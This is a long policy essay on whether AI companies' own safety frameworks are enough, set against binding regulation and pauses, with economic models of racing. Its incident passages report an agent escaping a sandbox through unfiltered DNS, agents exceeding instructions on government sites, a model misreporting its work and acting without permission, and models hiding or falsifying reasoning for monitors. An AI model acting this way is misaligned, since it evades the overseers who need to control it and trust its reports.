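# Corporate self-regulation of AI, and government action without a general pause in development

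## What self-regulation, public regulation and a pause mean, and what would count as sufficient

Under self-regulation, companies that build AI systems write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or jointly, with no legal duty to do so. Under public regulation, a legislature or government agency sets the rules and can punish companies that break them. A pause temporarily stops the development of more capable systems. In 2026 the strongest systems came from companies that worked mostly under their own rules, and some of the people running those companies were asking for public ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that on 30 November leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits or human control within hours of one another.

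### Frontier models and the harms in dispute

The dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. The frontier moves quickly, so a law that listed models by name would soon be out of date. Lawmakers tend to use a compute threshold instead, which is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay on the US government's handling of new models, a developer earns back much of the training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Even a few weeks' delay is therefore expensive, which gives developers a reason to dislike any rule that holds up a release, including their own.

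In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) counts four top American AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Meta trains large models too. Chinese startups made most of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies, so a rule about what it may contain has to apply before release.

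Three dangers come up often. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to, for example, break into networks or make a biological weapon. Fortune reported that Anthropic said it had thwarted a large cyberattack that AI carried out with little human involvement. Another is loss of control, where a model does something its developer did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it in time. Smaller incidents of this kind have already happened. Olson attributes the companies' sudden interest in slowing down to a series of hacking incidents, including one at OpenAI that involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

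The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. This is a matter of degree. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing the range. At one end is AI-written code for filtering data, which companies have used for years. At the other end are models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Self-improvement need not hurt anyone by itself. The worry is that it would leave people less time to notice the other two dangers and respond.

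### From private rules to a general pause

The possible arrangements range from purely private to fully public, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens when a company does not want to comply.

A safety framework is a form of self-regulation in which a company publishes which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires, and then judges for itself whether it has met those requirements. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often to a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own. Other laws can still give such a promise some force. For example, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, noted in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission had the job of enforcing the promises companies made to the White House that year.

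Companies can also give outside auditors and embedded evaluators access. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Both can find problems, but they can't make the company fix them unless a contract or law gives them that power.

In supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces rules under a public authority that can overrule it. American stockbrokers have been regulated this way for decades, and their body, FINRA, is the usual model for AI proposals. AI companies already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. An article in Lawfare says the Forum would need statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight to become like FINRA. Similar-sounding proposals can differ on these points. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs,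 recommends a federally overseen standards body as a "middle way", but the audits it would verify are voluntary.

Disclosure laws go further. They require a company to publish its safety plans, and the company may face penalties if it doesn't follow them, but it still decides how demanding the plans are. Blocking power is the legal authority to stop a model from being trained, used or released. Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator to have this power, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

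In a general pause, all developers stop training more capable AI models for a fixed time or until conditions are met. Pacing only slows certain steps of frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

More state involvement does not always mean stricter rules. A disclosure law can be undemanding, and a company can stop a project when no law requires it to. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Unlike a company bound by law, however, OpenAI remained free to decide otherwise the next time.

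### Four conditions

"Sufficient" needs a fixed meaning, or each side will claim it. An arrangement is sufficient only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its rules are strict enough for the danger.
2. Breaches can be seen.
3. Breaches cost something.
4. It reaches every developer that matters.

Restaurant inspections illustrate why meeting only three of the four conditions is not enough. Suppose a town has excellent hygiene rules and heavy fines, but inspectors may enter a kitchen only when the owner invites them. Inspectors never see a dirty kitchen, nobody pays a fine, and after a year or two restaurants ignore the rules. Now suppose the town lets inspectors enter uninvited but exempts one large restaurant. That restaurant saves on cleaning and cuts its prices. The others lose customers and start pressing the council for looser rules. Their complaint is fair, and the council ends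 up weakening the rules for everyone.

The first condition is the hardest to settle, because how strict the rules need to be depends on how large the danger is, and experts are far from agreeing on that. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published answers from about fifty researchers to the question of how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. The answers varied widely, according to Häggström (2026) in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*. One Stockholm researcher put the risk at zero, and someone who believes that will find almost any rule strict enough.

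There is a serious argument that no arrangement can do well on the second condition. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, separates the domestic use of AI, which he thinks governments can regulate, from the worldwide development of ever more capable models. He argues that a verification problem makes enforcing rules on that development fundamentally different from enforcing rules on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. If he is right, more ambitious rules are harder to enforce, because a worldwide pause, unlike a rule about products on sale, depends on seeing what every developer trains.

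Voluntary schemes are weakest on the last two. The think tank Third Way points out in *Check Before Launch* that a lab can walk away at any time from the pre-release testing that the US government offers developers. When labs can leave a scheme without penalty, a lab that breaches it risks little more than embarrassment, and the scheme covers only those that choose to stay.

An arrangement could pass the test and still be a bad idea, because it costs too much or protects the firms that can afford it. The conditions also do not cover who has the right to decide, which would remain an issue even if the companies' own rules worked perfectly. Amodei told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and, when Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, answered that no one had.

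### Who holds what

David Sacks thinks company responsibility is enough for now. He co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, writing that they were the frontier and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, also reports that Sacks rejected a waiver of antitrust law, which he said would let the companies form a cartel, and an approval process that would displace product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes.

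Sacks accepts standards for transparency and auditing, so long as the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with Bloomberg. His deeper objection is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. In reply to Amodei's later proposals, he wrote that compliance brings "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small makers of custom models cannot. This is a fair worry about badly drawn rules, but it has less force against a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold, since small firms would fall below it.

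President Trump takes the same side in public. In September, on the day he and the companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. His administration has acted less consistently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that officials privately concede a total hands-off approach is untenable. By then, fears about cyberattacks had pushed them into improvised regulation twice in one summer. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with export-control threats, licensing requirements, and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other. The White House position is therefore best read as opposition to writing new limits into law.

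Wheeler, now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants binding rules while development continues. He writes in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that without rules, companies act unilaterally in their own interest. Competition, he argues, makes this worse. In their Brookings essay *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Blair Levin call for a supervised process that develops standards, a market that rewards firms for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. They say the standards must be enforceable and the same for all. Otherwise, they warn, some firms will cut corners for profit and leave society to deal with the consequences, in a "race to the bottom".

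Wheeler does not want the state to license AI. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he called Altman's proposal for a licensing agency impractical and anti-competitive. He told Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, that he prefers technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. He thinks this would probably be a new agency, because existing ones lack the culture, structure and staff. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the September accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

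Wheeler acknowledges that the main difficulty is lawmakers' tendency to define the future by what they know today, which is risky when the technology changes this fast. He therefore prefers a regulator that can revise standards to a detailed statute, but this means nobody knows in advance how strict the standards will be. His plan is designed to meet the second, third and fourth conditions, and it leaves the first to a process that does not yet exist.

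The coalition letter of 16 September 2026 is more specific about what Congress should require. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed it with nineteen other organisations and five individuals. The signatories were not only AI safety specialists, and included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked the Senate for binding government standards for the companies and mandatory, independent evaluation of models before deployment, including deployment inside the company, which matters because a model can do harm, or help build its successor, before any customer sees it. They also opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They want federal minimum standards that states can add to.

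The signatories justified their demands by saying that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but pointed out that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter does not call for a pause, but it describes its demands as a minimum, which leaves room for signatories who want more.

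Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, wants a halt. His estimate of the risk was among the three highest in the *Svenska Dagbladet* survey. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not avert the danger and the driver has to stop. He also argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. He therefore wants companies to stop without waiting for a general pause. He and Sacks both say that a developer needs nobody's permission to stop, though only Häggström thinks it must.

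Others want the government to order a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause and a ban on superintelligence. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) contrasts his view with that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks such measures could raise the risk of an AI takeover.

Pacing falls somewhere between binding rules and a halt, and people disagree about where. Amodei argued for it in two essays in the autumn of 2026 as a way to continue development more safely. Olson called what the four companies endorsed that September a "potential pause", and markets fell on the news. Häggström thought development would still continue under the same proposal. Whether a pacing rule amounts to a halt depends largely on which step it slows and for how long. A waiting period that an agency can extend indefinitely, for example, could become a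 halt in practice.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **2023:** The White House obtains voluntary safety commitments from major AI companies.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order under which developers must share safety test results with the government.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
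- **September 2025:** California enacts a disclosure law for frontier developers.
- **12 June 2026:** The US government issues an export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5.
- **By 10 July 2026:** New models from OpenAI and Anthropic receive government nods before wide release.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, and Altman agrees within hours.
- **16 September 2026:** The coalition letter asks the Senate for binding standards.
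- **28 September 2026:** OpenAI halts the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and the heads of leading AI companies sign the voluntary accord.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei publishes his second essay, and OpenAI's founders call for shared limits on superintelligence.
- **2 December 2026:** VandeHei and Allen report that the autumn's calls for regulation have produced no new laws.

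## How a company's own safety framework decides whether a model is trained or released

In a safety framework, a company promises to have more protection in place the more dangerous a model turns out to be. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. All three have since revised their frameworks. By December 2026, Google DeepMind had done so three times and Anthropic eight times.

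### From a dangerous capability to a decision

The procedure is easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

The company first names a harm and the people who might cause it, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, in this case a model that could significantly help that person make and use the weapon. The threshold for new kinds of weapon is a model that a well-funded team could use in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The other two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

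Testers then check whether a model has reached a threshold. They have to try hard to draw out its abilities, because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. Anthropic used to specify tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024 because it thought fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. It has since relied on written arguments that draw on all the evidence, which leaves more to judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

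As safeguards against known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests and answers, vet the users it exempts from those filters, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and protect the model from theft. Its experts then draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release.

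Finally, Anthropic publishes a version of its Risk Report every three to six months and notes where it has removed something. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees can therefore use such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about those risks.

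Automated research is much harder to define than a weapon. Anthropic considers this threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress, so that two years' progress fits into one. In Anthropic's example, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company added that a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

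### Who decides, and who can change the rule

Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and scaling officer decide, then report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

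Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. A safety case is a written argument that the model is safe enough. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

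The people who apply the rule also help change it. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies' policies include provisions for updates and eight include conditions for halting development.

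In 2024, Anthropic reported a minor breach of its own safety policy. Reviewing its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, explaining that short deadlines produced rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the breach voluntarily. But it also judged the seriousness of its own breach and relaxed the deadline it had missed. A regulator might have agreed to the longer interval, but Anthropic would have needed its approval.

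### Thresholds, safeguards and rivals

The three frameworks have a similar structure but differ in what happens at a threshold. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

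| | Main thresholds | What must be in place | If competitors do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons; novel weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Listed safeguards and a Risk Report that weighs risk against benefit | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in three areas | Safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | May adjust its requirements |
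| Google | Critical Capability Levels, with tracked levels in some areas | An approved safety case before broad deployment | Notes that its security measures work fully only if the industry shares them |

OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025. The news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked it to commercial pressure to release models quickly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that before adjusting its safeguards it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because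 OpenAI mostly left open how certain it must be that a safeguard works.

Whereas OpenAI starts with a strict requirement that it may relax, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay unless its competitors' position allows one. Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise did not depend on competitors.

### The promise Anthropic gave up

Anthropic originally committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included this commitment in May 2025, though the company had by then loosened several details, with reasons for each change. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached that level, and in May it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

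Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, ended it. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. If a model could help a well-funded team create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer have security that would stop even well-resourced thieves, roughly level four on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises to apply at least its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the threat.

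Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are conditional and concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections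 match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a company whose safeguards are weak or unknown, where a firm commitment would be most useful to the public and most expensive for the company. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

The best defence of the change starts from the purpose of the original promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. One goal was to create a "forcing function". If a company has declared that it cannot safely train a certain model without certain protections, its staff have a reason to get them ready in time. This works while the protections are achievable. Once they aren't, the company has to stop, break its word or rewrite the rule, and a rule that everyone expects it to rewrite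 no longer puts pressure on staff. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also sees value in the new Risk Reports, though they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

Critics reply that Anthropic could have been honest from the start. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that if the company had always meant to hold back only if others did the same, it could have written that into the policy. Instead, it wrote what looked like an unconditional promise, and readers took it as one. Employees, customers and lawmakers may have relied on it, for instance when deciding how urgently the industry needed a law. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to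 weaken their own commitments.

The critics are right about what Anthropic removed, and the defenders may well be right that the promise would have failed under pressure. But the defence does little to show that company rules are enough. If a careful developer cannot realistically keep a strict rule while its rivals ignore it, the rule needs to bind the rivals too. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion in the policy, where it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments.

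### A threshold reached in November

The new version faced its first serious test within nine months. In early November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the policy's threshold for automated research. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company also said that it had previously noticed such an acceleration in research only after it had happened, and that it might rewrite the policy. On 10 November it declared the threshold met. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because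 the policy counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one.

Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, which saw non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold's definition only a week before that date. Nothing suggests that it did so to avoid a finding that its models had crossed the threshold, and its explanation, that a steady pace is no sign of runaway progress, makes sense. But because Anthropic both defines the threshold and assesses whether its models have reached it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed the definition to correct it or because the change was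 convenient.

When the threshold is reached, Anthropic's current policy lets the company continue after it has published its reasoning. The policy also calls for more ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development inside the company, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and a Risk Report reviewed by at least one independent expert. The May 2025 version was built on a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

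### Stopping without being told to

Companies paused AI work several times in 2026. In September, International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations, and that OpenAI had paused work in August after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's pause appears consistent with its framework, in which Critical is the level that calls for safeguards during development.

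OpenAI's halt later in September began with an escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment in which a model can practise. On 20 September, an AI agent training on search tasks tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found that the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used this gap to contact a public chatbot outside. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report by China's state broadcaster, gives the timing from OpenAI's technical account. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI then blocked the gap at two layers.

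On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case an agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after this disclosure, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the company's second pause in three months, after one in July that followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

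OpenAI showed real restraint. The alarm worked, people acted on it quickly, and the company stopped far more than the one faulty run, in the same week that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI gave no one else a say in the restart. Its condition for resuming was its own confidence, which a hurried company could reach sooner than a cautious one.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, gave the details in the Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without help, a capability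 customers pay for. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Neither fault is the kind of dangerous capability that OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and the company responded by giving up a launch that was perhaps only days away. This is good evidence for David Sacks's view that a developer can slow down whenever it chooses. It also shows an advantage of discretion, because a rule limited to weapons and hacking might have allowed the launch. But outsiders don't know what standard OpenAI applied, and it can apply a different one to the next model. The company said it would concentrate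 on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

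The sources were anonymous, and the views of two dozen people cannot show what most of the staff think. Their account is partly reassuring, since the models they worried about were still unreleased. More troubling, they said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Every later step in a safety framework depends on the test results. If a model can mislead its testers, the company may choose the wrong safeguards and publish a mistaken report in good faith.

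The companies' staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but it does not by itself stop the company from training a stronger one or using it for AI research, which are the activities that Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and automated research address.

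## Why a company's incentives fall short of the public interest, and what liability changes

OpenAI gave up a product launch in September 2026 although no law required it to. Whether a company does so again depends partly on how much it would lose by being careful compared with being careless. A developer pays for its own precautions, but other people suffer much of the harm if it skips them. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the decision.

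### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a harm H by d. It prevents an expected loss of d times H, so society gains if

dH > c

A company compares different sums. It bears only a share s of the harm, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. If the precaution delays a release or makes the product less useful, the company also loses m in sales to rivals. It therefore adopts the precaution only if

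sdH > c + m

The lost sales do not appear in the first formula because rivals gain roughly what the company loses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs a company $50 million, loses it another $30 million in sales, and cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected social gain is $200 million (1% of $20 billion), four times what the precaution costs. But a company that bears 10% of the harm would give up $80 million to save an expected $20 million, so it declines. If it bore half the harm, it would save an expected $100 million and adopt the precaution.

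| Share of the harm the company bears | Loss it expects to avoid | Acting alone, at $80 million | If all rivals must do the same, at $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Declines | Complies only because it has to |
| 30% | $60 million | Declines | Gains from the rule |
| 50% | $100 million | Adopts | Gains from the rule |

A rule that binds every rival removes m, because customers can no longer avoid the delay by switching to a competitor. The precaution is then worth taking for any company that bears more than 25% of the harm, down from 40%. A company that bears between 25% and 40% would not act alone but would benefit from a rule for everyone, so executives who ask for regulation while they continue to race may be sincere. A company that bears less than 25% would be better off without the rule and has a reason to lobby against it.

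For AI, s may be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms affect third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is sexual imagery made of a person without consent. The victim suffers the social and psychological harm, and the developer of the image model may never hear of it.

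Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, shows this from inside a company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants a second prospectus for those. A prospectus exists to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so this isn't evidence of bad faith, but the document covers a disaster only to the extent that it would cost shareholders money. For instance, when Anthropic warns that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures,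 the consequences it lists are more safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also warned in the filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, which is something like m.

### The race to the precipice

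The formula treats m as a fixed number, but what a company loses by being careful depends on how careful its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

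A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level, because the prize is worth something only if no disaster follows. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

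When μ (how much skill matters in the race) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%. The inputs are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and it falls as μ increases, because cutting corners helps less when skill matters more.

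Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. With two hostile teams (e = 1) and μ raised to 2, both teams choose complete safety if nobody knows anyone's capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. Adding teams can lower the risk, contrary to the usual rule, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to sacrifice safety.

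The model assumes one finish line, one choice of safety level and no chance to respond to others' actions. Full enmity is also a strong assumption for companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that threatens the wider economy.

In later models, developers can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can restrain each other without government intervention. At intermediate levels of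 risk, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

Information now has the opposite effect. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, because knowing that a rival is close is dangerous when a team can only cut corners, but useful when firms can hold back in response to each other's restraint. The later model seems the better guide to frontier developers, who watch each other's releases and adjust. It gives some reason to hope that companies will slow down by themselves, but only if they believe the danger to their own profits is high. Fudenberg and Koh add that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society.

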